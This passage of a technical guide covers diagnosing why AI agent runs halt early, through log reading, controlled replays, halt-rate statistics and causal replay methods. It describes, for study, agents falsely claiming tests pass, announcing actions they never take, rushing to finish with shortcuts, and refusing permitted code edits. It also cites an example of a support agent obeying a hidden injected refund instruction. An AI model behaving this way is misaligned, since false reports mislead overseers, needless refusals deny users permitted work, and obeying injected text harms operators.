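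A summary can still list a fault after the fault has cleared. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) tracked individual entries from one summary to the next and found that 90.0 per cent of those carried over were identical. An entry such as "the database is unavailable" could therefore stay in the context long after the database recovered, and the agent might stop without trying it again. The only tool error in the log would then be an old one from before a compaction.

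### When the model stops by itself

If the investigator has ruled out limits, lost context and infrastructure faults, the model may have stopped early. Its last reply usually has the same stop signals as the last reply of a successful run, so the investigator has to check whether the reply matches the record of the work.

When the model declares the task done, investigators can compare its claims with the tool results. If it reports that all tests pass, the log should contain a test run after the last edit, with no failures. If that run failed, or there was none, the model ended the run on a false or unsupported claim. The model's context may still have contributed, for example if the scaffold had cut the failures out of a long test log.

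The model may instead stop to ask the user a question. This is reasonable if it needs something only the user can supply, but in an unattended run nobody answers, so the run halts. The investigator should look for the answer in the context the model received. If it was there, the model overlooked it. If the user had supplied it but it was no longer in the context, compaction is the more likely cause.

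Anthropic's older documentation says the model sometimes returns empty replies of two or three tokens with `end_turn`, particularly after tool results. One cause is a scaffold that adds text immediately after each result. The model picks up the pattern that the user always speaks next and ends its turn, so the scaffold's formatting contributes to the stop even though the model produces it. Resending the conversation unchanged doesn't help, but removing the added text may. A new message such as "Please continue" is a last resort.

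#### Winding up before the context is full

A model may also rush to finish because it estimates that its context window is nearly full. In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* that when Sonnet 4.5 estimated it was near the limit, it summarized its progress, took shortcuts and sometimes left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and worked around it by enabling a million-token window but using no more than 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally.

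That workaround is close to a controlled test, since it changes how much room the model appears to have while the scaffold's limit stays fixed. But Cognition was describing its experience with one model and did not report how often this happened. It is unclear whether models released in 2026 still behave this way. In the large 2026 experiments on long runs, Salle and colleagues recorded scores and lost rules, and Min and colleagues recorded errors and repeated calls, but neither measured this behavior. Bi and colleagues' category of premature termination covers any agent that stops before the task is complete, whatever the reason.

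In a log, this behaviour would appear as an `end_turn` well below the context window's limit, perhaps with remarks from the model about limited space. Such remarks are weak evidence, like any other explanation the model gives. The evidence would be stronger if the agent regularly continued past that point when the investigator changed only the window, making it larger.

#### Intended actions that never became tool calls

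Zhang and colleagues audited Kimi K2.7 for a less visible kind of early stop, in which the model's reasoning describes an action it is about to take but the reply is empty. For each scaffold, a script searched for these cases in four attempts at each of ClawMark's 100 tasks.

| Scaffold | Attempts with a gap (95% interval) | Valid completion | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi CLI | 40.50% (36.25 to 44.75) | 99.25% | 11.93 |
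| Codex CLI | 6.75% (4.50 to 9.25) | 100% | 11.96 |
| OpenCode | 0% | 88.00% | 70.36 |
| DeepAgents | 0% | 53.25% | 58.65 |

Pi CLI and Codex CLI, the two scaffolds with gaps, have very low scores despite almost perfect rates of valid completion, but the gaps explain little of the shortfall. Under both scaffolds, attempts with a gap scored less than 1.3 points below attempts without one. Even a loss of 1.3 points in each of the 40.5 per cent of Pi CLI attempts with a gap would lower its mean by only about half a point, and it trails OpenCode by more than 58. Most Codex CLI attempts had no gap and still scored about 12. The audit doesn't identify what accounts for most of the difference.

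The definition is also narrow. If a model writes "I will now update the spreadsheet" and then ends its turn without a tool call, that would not count, because the reply contains visible text. The audit may therefore miss much of the wider problem of models announcing work and not doing it. For OpenCode, 48 attempts timed out with incomplete records, and Zhang and colleagues inferred from how the scaffold works that the missing parts contained no gaps.

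The scaffolds also responded differently to faulty replies. Codex CLI retried tool calls with malformed JSON, and Pi CLI restarted only after one kind of message error. Neither rule covers a reply that contains no tool call. Such a reply looks like a normal ending, so an agent can leave its work unfinished and still have the run recorded as a valid completion. An investigator can find these cases only if the log includes the model's reasoning.

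### Look-alikes and the entries that separate them

| Look-alikes | Log entry that separates them |
|---|---|
| The model gave up, or the run reached a cap | The scaffold's exit status; at a cap, the last reply often still contains a tool call |
| The process crashed, or an outside timer killed it | The launcher's record of the kill, or near-identical durations across runs |
| The agent was stuck, or a loop detector misfired | The results of the repeated calls: identical if it was stuck, changing if it was making progress |
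| The model abandoned a search, or the scaffold ignored a pause | The last stop reason: `end_turn` or `pause_turn` |
| The model wrote a malformed tool call, or the reply was cut off | The stop reason of that reply: `max_tokens` if it reached its length limit |
| The reply reached its length limit, or the context window was full | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` |
| The model was overcautious, or compaction removed a permission | The first request after compaction, compared with the one before it |
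| The model wandered until the turn limit, or compaction made it repeat work | Repeated calls that begin just after a compaction event |
| The model stopped in mid-task, or the scaffold ran out of retries | Failed requests (429 or a 500-range code) after the last successful response |
| The model declined, or a tool failed | The last tool result before the message: a timeout or error if the tool failed |
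| The model wound up early, or its context was really full | Input tokens in the last request, compared with the window's size |
| The model finished its work, or an intended action never became a tool call | The reasoning in the last reply: an announced action with no tool call after it |

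## Replaying the run with one layer changed at a time

When a log shows that a model declined a task with a reminder from the scaffold in its context, an investigator still can't tell whether the model would have continued without the reminder. To find out, the investigator has to replay the run, which means running the agent again from a recorded point. The investigator restores the state just before the halt, resends the identical request several times to see how often the halt recurs, and then does the same with one layer changed. Each condition is an arm of the experiment, and the unchanged arm is the baseline.

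### Restoring the state and measuring the baseline

How much the investigator has to restore depends on how the run halted. If the model wrote a refusal, the investigator can test its next reply by resending the logged request, which contains all of the model's input. If the run ended at a turn limit or after a tool timeout, the investigator has to run the scaffold again, with the files, databases and processes its tools use restored to their state at that moment.

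One way to rebuild that environment is to save a checkpoint at every step of the original run, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *DoVer*, so that any step can be loaded and resumed. They had to collect new failed runs because the published logs contained only messages, which are not enough for a replay. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs, instead starts from the initial state, re-executes every recorded action and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. This needs no checkpoints, but it works only in a deterministic environment, so it would not suit a run that browsed live websites.

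The replay should use a copy of the environment, because an agent that issued a refund before it halted may otherwise issue it again. The investigator also has to check that the restored state matches the original. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates this question from whether the attribution is accurate.

The baseline is necessary because a hosted model can answer the same request differently each time. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) resent three requests to a hosted model, byte for byte and with the same random seed. None of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. A model on servers they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic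 depends on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting at all.

Different wording does not matter if the agent halts anyway. The quantity to compare is the halt rate, the share of replays in an arm that halt. If $h_0$ is the halt rate in the baseline and $h_L$ the rate after a change to layer $L$, the estimated effect of the change is

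$$\Delta_L = h_0 - h_L.$$

Canale and Soulis use the same subtraction for task success. To test a replacement action, they let the agent continue from it five times. They then restore the same state, replay the agent's original action, and let it continue five more times. They call this second arm a placebo because it includes everything except the correction. Without it, they would credit the diagnosis with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

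The rate at which agents recover without guidance varies too much to assume a figure. Canale and Soulis cite a study, SymTrace, in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.90 per cent of failures. In the Sentry experiment described earlier, about a third of agents got out of their immediate trouble without guidance.

The investigator should exclude the original run from the baseline, since it was chosen because it halted. The arms should be run in random order, so that a change at the provider during testing affects them all equally. The replays should not all be sent at once, because that could cause rate-limit errors unrelated to the original halt. The investigator should also check which model served each reply, because Anthropic's sticky routing can send replays to the fallback model for about an hour after a classifier block.

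The investigator should decide what counts as the halt before replaying the run. If the original run ended in a refusal and a replay ends in a timeout, the replay didn't reproduce the halt, but it didn't show that the agent would continue either, so the investigator should count such endings separately.

### How many replays are enough

Suppose a halt recurs in 30 per cent of identical replays. An investigator who deletes an irrelevant sentence and replays the run once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the agent continue, and may then conclude that the sentence caused the halt.

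A single unchanged replay is no better. It will probably continue too, which could suggest that the original halt was a passing fault. The chance of seeing a halt at least once in $n$ replays is $1-(1-h)^n$, where $h$ is the halt rate. For a 95 per cent chance,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-h)}.$$

With $h = 0.3$ this gives 8.4, so the investigator needs nine replays. The number is five if the halt recurs half the time and 29 if it recurs 10 per cent of the time.

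Seeing the halt once shows only that it can recur. Comparing two arms takes more replays, and the number depends mostly on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between halt rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

If the baseline halt rate is 70 per cent, about 21 replays per arm are enough to detect a fall to 30 per cent. Detecting a fall to 50 per cent takes about 90 per arm, and a fall to 65 per cent about 1,370. Twenty replays per arm are therefore reasonable for finding a layer that accounts for most of a halt, but too few to rule out small contributions.

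Five continuations per arm, as in ReplayRCA, are too few to settle an individual case. Even five halts in five replays are compatible with a true halt rate as low as 57 per cent. Canale and Soulis can use so few because they average over 62 failed runs. They also kept only failures that suit the method, those that the agent repaired by itself in at most one of the five placebo continuations. Someone explaining a particular halt can't discard it for recurring too rarely, and has to run more replays.

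### What each arm isolates

| Arm | What it isolates | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Send the logged request straight to the provider's API | Whether the halt needs the scaffold's live handling, such as its retries, hooks and limits | Headers and default settings that the scaffold's client library supplied |
| Remove or neutralize one instruction | Whether that text contributed | The length of the context; the sense of other passages that refer to the text |
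| Raise one limit | Whether the limit cut off a run that would have gone on | The model's pacing, if its context mentions the limit |
| Substitute a recorded tool result | Whether the original result led to the halt | The match between what the agent reads and the actual environment |
| Shorten the history | Whether the length of the history, or something in the removed part, contributed | The facts, permissions and earlier mistakes in the removed part |
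| Change the model | Whether the halt depends on the original model | The safety classifiers, default settings, size of the context window and sometimes the scaffold's prompt |

**Calling the API without the scaffold** removes the scaffold's code but keeps its text, because the logged request still contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any reminders. If the model refuses this request as often as before, the scaffold's retries and hooks are not needed for the refusal, but the scaffold's wording may be. An investigator could instead send only the user's original task. This quickly tests whether the model refuses the task itself, but it removes so much at once that a change in the result would not identify the layer responsible.

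**Raising a limit** almost always lets the agent take at least one more step, so the investigator should decide in advance how far the run has to get. While building ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis set aside 31 runs that had reached their step budget. In 26 of them the agent had already completed the task, so a larger budget would only have let it continue after finishing.

**A substituted tool result** can contradict the environment. Suppose a package installation timed out, and the investigator replaces the error in the history with a success message. The agent will then try to use a package that isn't there. If it halts then, the investigator can't tell from that halt what would have happened if the package server had worked. To test the tool, the investigator has to restore the environment to its state before the call and also install the package.

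The agent also has to keep running live after the substitution, because editing the finished transcript would not show whether the agent recovers from a fault or passes it on. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that search for evidence over several rounds, replaces the evidence at one round and resumes the agent at the next.

**Shortening the history** removes information as well as length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed, but not run, an experiment that separates the two effects. One arm gives the agent a short history, and another gives it a long history of harmless filler with as many tokens and turns as the original. If the agent does worse with the filler than with the short history, length is the problem. Two more arms compare the agent's own history with a copy in which the errors are corrected, so any difference comes from the errors.

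The content of a history can affect a model's behaviour even when its length is fixed. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues on repeated social dilemmas, replacing most of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent. The source of a passage can matter too. When Chen and colleagues moved wrong claims, unchanged, from a model's own reasoning into messages from the user, a tool or memory, the model explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Replacement text should therefore keep the role and position of the original.

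**Changing the model** also changes the classifiers. If a classifier blocked the original run and the agent continues on another model, the investigator can't tell whether the new model or its classifier made the difference. An operator usually can't switch off the provider's classifiers to test their effect directly. The closest substitute is to replay the run without the passage that seems to have triggered the block. This can show whether the passage was the trigger, but not whether the classifier was right to react to it.

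A text refusal is easier to interpret because the original model wrote it. But the new model's classifier may block the request before that model can refuse, which is another reason to count different endings separately.

If none of these arms changes the halt rate, two layers may each be enough to stop the run, so the next arm should change both together.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a coding agent reads a file, writes that it is not allowed to modify the code, and ends its turn without a tool call. The log contains an ordinary `end_turn` and a reminder that the scaffold attached to the file, much as in the malware-reminder case. The investigator resends the request 20 times in each of four arms and counts text refusals.

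| Arm | Refusals | Halt rate (95% interval) | Reduction from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 of 20 | 70% (48 to 85) | |
| Scaffold reminder removed | 1 of 20 | 5% (1 to 24) | 65 (36 to 81) |
| Neutral system prompt | 13 of 20 | 65% (43 to 82) | 5 (−23 to 32) |
| Another model, reminder kept | 0 of 20 | 0% (0 to 16) | 70 (43 to 85) |

The intervals for the halt rates are Wilson score intervals. For an observed rate $p$ in $n$ replays, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

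$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The intervals for the reductions come from Newcombe's hybrid score method, which combines the Wilson limits of the two arms. If the baseline rate $p_1$ has limits $l_1$ and $u_1$, and the changed arm's rate $p_2$ has limits $l_2$ and $u_2$, the reduction lies between

$$p_1-p_2-\sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-p_2)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad p_1-p_2+\sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2+(p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

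For the reminder, the limits are $0.65-\sqrt{0.219^2+0.186^2}=0.363$ and $0.65+\sqrt{0.155^2+0.041^2}=0.810$. The simpler textbook formula, which adds the two arms' estimated variances, works badly with counts like these because it estimates zero variance for the 0 of 20 on the other model.

Removing the reminder clearly lowers the halt rate. The estimated drop is 65 percentage points, and the lower limit of the interval is 36. Because the investigator compared three arms with the same baseline, at least one large difference was more likely to appear by chance. Dividing the 5 per cent error rate among the three comparisons allows for this and widens the interval to 29 to 83 points, which still excludes zero.

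The system prompt's effect is harder to judge. With the prompt changed, there was one fewer refusal in 20 replays, which is consistent with no effect, but also with a reduction of 32 percentage points or an increase of 23. The investigator can report no evidence of an effect, but cannot conclude that the system prompt played no part. Detecting a true difference of five points would take the 1,370 replays per arm calculated above, which is hardly worthwhile when another change removes nearly all the refusals.

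The halt mostly disappears if an investigator either removes the reminder or keeps it and changes the model, so the reminder and the original model are joint causes. An investigator who had tried only another model would have blamed the original model, and one who had tried only removing the reminder would have blamed the scaffold.

The investigator has not tried the other model without the reminder. The existing runs already show that both layers contributed, but this arm would complete the calculation of their combined effect, as described earlier for the malware reminder. If $q$ is the halt rate in the missing arm, the combined effect is $0.70-0.05-0+q$. Because $q$ can't be negative, this is at least 65 percentage points, so the estimate already implies that the two layers act mainly together.

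The finding should also mention the single refusal without the reminder. The true refusal rate in that arm could be as high as 24 per cent, so removing the reminder may not be a complete repair. The experiment does not show that the reminder's meaning caused the refusals, because the investigator deleted the text instead of replacing it with inert text of equal length. All 80 replays started from one file and one task, so more replays from that state would narrow the intervals but would not show whether the reminder stops other runs.

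### Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay (Shah, June 2026) formalizes this kind of experiment by treating a run as a structural causal model, which describes how each variable depends on those before it. At each step $k$, the agent takes an action and receives a tool's result, and the finished run gets an outcome score between 0 and 1. The agent's model samples each action from a distribution that depends on the exact state before it, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and message history.

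An intervention changes one variable, after which the agent decides everything later in the run afresh. Shah defines five:

- `do_resample` draws the action at step $k$ again, with nothing else changed;
- `do_action` forces a particular action;
- `do_observation` replaces a tool result;
- `do_context` edits the history;
- `do_policy` switches to another model from step $k$ onwards.

Each intervention runs several times, producing a distribution of outcomes. Shah's software reports the share of bad outcomes with a Wilson interval. It calculates the interval for a difference by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the observed results.

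#### Finding the step where the outcome became fixed

To find the responsible step, Causal Agent Replay holds the earlier actions fixed, resamples one step and lets the agent continue. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent then looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund step only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

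Resampling alone does not identify that decision. When the investigator resamples the order lookup, the agent also remakes every later decision, including the decision to refund, so some of the new runs will end well and the lookup will appear to matter. Shah's point-of-commitment rule solves this by selecting the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero, after which resampling no longer prevents the failure.

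The same rule can help an investigator decide where to start the replays. If the agent halts in all 20 baseline replays and in every arm with a changed layer, it may have committed to halting before the replays' starting point, for example by writing in its plan that the task is forbidden. Moving the starting point back one step at a time would show where the halt rate first falls.

#### Splitting the credit between steps

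Testing one step at a time also fails when two steps cause a failure only together. Shah handles this case with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The method considers every order in which the steps could be added to the set held at their original actions, and averages how much each step raises the probability of failure when it is added.

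Suppose a run fails only if steps 0 and 1 both go wrong, and a resampled step goes wrong with probability 0.3, the value implied by the total in Shah's test. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in $S$ keep their original, wrong actions. With both held, failure is certain. With one held it has probability 0.3, and with neither held 0.09. The share of step 0 is

$$\phi_0=\tfrac12\big[(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)\big]=0.455.$$

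Step 1 has the same share as step 0, and together they account for the difference of 0.91 between holding both steps and holding neither. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Testing one step at a time would overstate the total, because resampling step 1 lowers the failure rate by 0.70 and resampling step 0, which also redraws step 1, lowers it by 0.91.

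Shah tested the estimators on artificial causal models with known answers. The tests show that the estimators work when their assumptions hold, but not how well the method would work on real agents. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

### DoVer, REFLECT and CausalFlow

Three related methods also test a suspected error by changing it and continuing the run. Each tries to correct the error, while Shah's basic test only lets the agent decide again.

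#### DoVer

DoVer is designed for systems where an orchestrator, a coordinating agent, gives instructions to other agents. A language model splits the log into trials, each made up of a plan and the attempt to carry it out, and proposes an error in each trial. DoVer then edits the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions, resumes from that point and runs the edited version three times. The edited trials succeeded 18 to 28 per cent of the time on tasks from the benchmarks GAIA and AssistantBench, and 49 per cent of the time on GSMPlus mathematics problems under a different agent framework.

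Ma and colleagues count a suspected error as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. They count it as refuted if the agent carries out the edit in at least two runs but makes little progress. Between 29 and 67 per cent of the trials on GAIA and AssistantBench were inconclusive, often because the agent did not carry out the edit.

The validation rule does not subtract the success rate of unedited continuations. If that rate is 30 per cent, a useless edit would pass the two-out-of-three test 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent of the time if the rate is 7 per cent. Ma and colleagues do compare DoVer with two methods in which the model criticizes its finished answer and tries again, and neither fixed any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. This suggests that the failures were hard to fix, but those methods acted at the end of the run, so they can't replace an unedited continuation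 from the point of the edit.

#### REFLECT

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the replay to improve the diagnosis. The method proposes a faulty step, writes a correction specific to that diagnosis and replays the run with it. If the replay succeeds where the original run failed, the method uses the contrast between the two runs as evidence to revise its judgement about which step was at fault. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same auditing model, with the largest gains on structured records of tool use.

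Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that REFLECT inserts the correction as a message in the recorded conversation, and that Lin and colleagues ran placebo controls and controls that corrected the wrong step. Both kinds of control are also useful for studying halts. A message such as "you may edit this file" might restart an agent simply because it is a new message, and a neutral message in the same place would test for that.

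#### CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) works with single agents and needs no checkpoints. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes up to three small corrections. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and CausalFlow keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent) across four benchmarks of mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

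For some of these repairs, no program could execute the corrected steps, so CausalFlow used a language model to predict the outcome instead of replaying the run. It did this for both web benchmarks, which account for 181 of the repairs, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it also did this for the mathematics problems. A manual check of 30 repairs on each web benchmark confirmed 90.9 per cent on one and 86.2 per cent on the other. The model that proposed corrections could also see the right answer, and without that answer, results on the web search benchmark fell by 21 percentage points.

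Accepting a change after one success in three replays is also risky if the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the agent would recover by itself 30 per cent of the time, a useless change would pass 66 per cent of the time. On the programming benchmark, a method that simply rewrote its answers repaired 80.3 per cent of failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate, without identifying any faulty step. A high repair rate is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the cause.

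### Adapting these methods from steps to layers

All four methods locate a step, and DoVer also identifies an agent. None was built to distinguish, for example, a halt caused by the model from one caused by the scaffold. Using them for that purpose requires changing what they measure, what they alter and which failures they include.

They measure whether the task succeeded, whereas the test for a halt is whether the run continued, even to a wrong answer.

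Of Shah's five interventions, `do_observation` can test a tool result, `do_context` an instruction or a summary, and `do_policy` the model. None of the five interventions changes a turn limit, a retry rule, a rate limit or a safety classifier, because the causal model describes what the agent reads and does, not the program and services around it. Testing a limit or a retry rule requires another intervention that changes the scaffold's settings but keeps the recorded messages the same.

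A layer also acts throughout a run rather than at a single step. Removing a scaffold reminder, for example, means removing every copy, not just the one at the step under test. For the same reason, the point-of-commitment rule can show when a halt became fixed, but not which of the layers present at that moment caused it.

Existing tests also leave out many of the failures that matter here. Ma and colleagues exclude crashes and other conventional software errors, and study runs that continue uninterrupted to a bad result. Canale and Soulis exclude runs that ended because they hit an API error, had their output cut off or ran out of steps. These exclusions make sense for finding an agent's mistakes, but they mean the published success rates don't apply to halts caused by infrastructure or limits.

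One DoVer case shows how a failed edit to an agent's instructions can point to a problem in another layer, in this case its tools. The agent had to find a link at the bottom of a web article, and the edit told its browsing agent to jump straight there. The browsing agent had no tool for doing that, so it scrolled down one screen and failed. Ma and colleagues classified the case as inconclusive. After they added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits could solve this case and two others.

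Shapley shares can be calculated for layers too. Suppose the missing arm in the worked example, with the other model and no reminder, produces no refusals in 20 replays. The reminder's share of the 70-point halt rate is then

$$\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(0.70-0.05)\big]=0.325,$$

or 32.5 points, and the original model's share is 37.5. These add up to 70, unlike the separate reductions of 65 and 70.

Such shares are easy to misread. Removing the reminder would cut the halt rate by 65 points, twice its share of 32.5. The shares also depend on which other model the investigator chose. If that model had refused in 40 per cent of replays with the reminder and never without it, the reminder's share would rise to 52.5 points and the original model's would fall to 17.5, with no change to the original agent. An operator deciding what to repair will usually learn more from the halt rate in each arm.

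The number of replays also grows quickly. Changing seven layers one at a time takes eight arms, or 160 replays at 20 per arm, while testing every combination takes 128 arms and 2,560 replays. Shah reduces the number by sampling some of the orders in which steps can be added. The same would work for layers, but an investigator can usually do better by testing combinations of only the layers that the log gives some reason to suspect.

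## How accurate transcript readings and replays are

Replays take time and money, so most people who explain a failed run only read its transcript or have a language model read it. Researchers have measured how accurate such readings are, but usually at identifying the step where a run went wrong rather than the layer responsible for a halt. They have scrutinized replays less, and a 2026 experiment shows that a common check on replays can pass even when the replay is wrong.

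### Naming the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs in which several agents worked together. A language model, called the judge, reads a log and names the agent and the step responsible. Its answer counts as right if it matches the annotation. The best accuracy in that paper was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, did not name the step accurately enough to be useful either. Later methods scored higher on the same benchmark, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) notes disagreement about how much of the gain is genuine.

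Annotators can disagree about which step was decisive. *Who&When Pro* (July 2026) avoids this problem by placing errors at known steps. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the agent continue until it fails. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three judges on 311 of these runs, in which an agent does household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 found the injected error in 58.8 per cent of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3 per cent.

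Known labels don't guarantee a fair test, however. Xu and Gao also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it the reasoning from only one step at a time, so it could not check a step against the rest of the run. It still found the error in all 311 text-game runs and in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs by a second agent. The injected errors were evidently identifiable from their wording. As a side effect of the injection, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the error in 310 of the 311 text-game runs.

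Judges can learn such shortcuts. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the text-game labels. Both scored almost 100 per cent, but they lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not fine-tuned on those labels, lost at most 9 points. Their scores probably reflect some real reading of the run, whereas a near-perfect score from a specialised judge deserves more suspicion.

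Accuracy on injected errors may not carry over to failures that agents produce on their own either. On a different benchmark, AFTraj, a word-frequency classifier was right on 65.7 per cent of injected errors but only 20.0 per cent of natural ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1 and 54.5 per cent respectively.

A more basic difficulty with halts is that the decisive step may not exist. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and looked for an action that had made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 runs. In the other 530, the agent stopped, often by handing the customer to a human, while it could still have completed the task. By convention, the label in these runs goes to the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end. Always naming the last step, without reading anything, is therefore right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data. On the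 failures where replay confirms a decisive step, the same rule does little better than chance.

Canale and Soulis use no labels. In their benchmark ReplayRCA, agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each read 62 failed runs. The models were told that the runs had failed but not why. For each run, each model picked one step and proposed one replacement action for it. Canale and Soulis then tested the replacement against the placebo described earlier.

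The best reader, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 63. The weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so these results don't support choosing one model over another.

These averages also don't show how much a model's readings of the same run can vary. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 runs a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 per cent of them. An investigator who has a model read one halted run should ask it several times and treat differing answers as a warning.

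A repair can succeed without being made where the failure began. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the amount are both valid repairs. More importantly for halts, both change the agent's actions. None of the results so far measures how well a reader can distinguish a model's mistake from a fault in the scaffold or a tool.

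### Agreement between readers

When nobody knows the true cause, researchers often measure whether independent readers assign the same label. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two readers who both choose the commonest label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which we would expect them to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

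Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify summaries of 41 papers on agent failures. On one question, the models agreed on 32 papers (78 per cent). The agreement expected by chance was 36 per cent, so kappa was $(0.78-0.36)/(1-0.36)=0.66$. On another question, they agreed on 38 papers (93 per cent), but kappa was only 0.70 because both models answered "no" for almost every paper, which raised the agreement expected by chance to 76 per cent.

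If the model causes 90 per cent of an operator's halts, a reader who always answers "the model" will be right 90 per cent of the time but have a kappa of 0. Kappa also measures agreement rather than accuracy, and two readers who see the same incomplete transcript can agree on a wrong answer.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports kappa for human and automatic readers. Harbor is a framework for running agents on many benchmarks. Two experienced annotators independently labelled 200 failed runs using 12 failure modes and agreed with a kappa of 0.66. A calibrated judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.51 against the reference labels, and Shi and colleagues then used it to label 6,028 runs. They combined the six modes with a kappa below 0.5 under "Others".

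Even the human figure allows for much disagreement, and counts based on the judge's labels are subject to both sources of error. The failure modes mostly describe what the agent got wrong, such as a false answer or a bug in its code. The audit therefore measures how reliably people and models classify failures, but not how reliably they identify the layer responsible.

### Naming the layer

The most direct test of attributing an error to a layer involves commands that change between the model and the program that runs them. Several programs handle a command along the way, including the scaffold and the shell (the program that interprets commands), and any of them can alter it, so `console.log("test")` may arrive as `console.log(test)`. The transcript contains the command as the model wrote it and the resulting error, but not the altered text, so a reader will naturally assume that the model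 made the mistake.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, collected failed commands from real work sessions with Claude Code and Codex. Two annotators agreed on the cause of 102 of them, though in some cases direct evidence from execution overrode their label. In 56 of the 102, something between the model and the program had changed the command. In most of the others, the model had written a faulty command.

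Yang and colleagues compared their own method with the three judges from Who&When on these failures. Their method replaces the receiving program with a harmless stand-in that records what arrives. Of the three judges, one reads the whole log at once, another reads it step by step, and the third repeatedly halves the section it searches.

| Method | Path failures it recognised (of 56) | Other failures it blamed on the path (of 46) | Kappa |
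|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the whole log | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Judge reading step by step | 29 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Judge using binary search | 25 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Separate judge on qwen3-coder-plus | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Record of what each program received | 54 | 1 | 0.77 |

The judge that read the whole log attributed 97 of the 102 cases to the model. The step-by-step judge correctly attributed about half of the path failures to the path, but it wrongly did the same for almost as large a share of the other cases, so it did little better than chance.

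This test probably underestimates what a good reader could do today. The three Who&When judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, with prompts meant for naming an agent and a step. Yang and colleagues then had to translate the judges' answers into layers. But a stronger model would still not see what the program received, because the transcript doesn't include it.

The result also covers only one kind of fault. Yang and colleagues sampled separately from the cases under each of their method's verdicts, so 56 in 102 is not an estimate of how often the path is the cause. A failed command doesn't necessarily halt a run. Of 306 path failures in the work sessions, the agent overcame 162 by retrying and dropped the command in the other 144.

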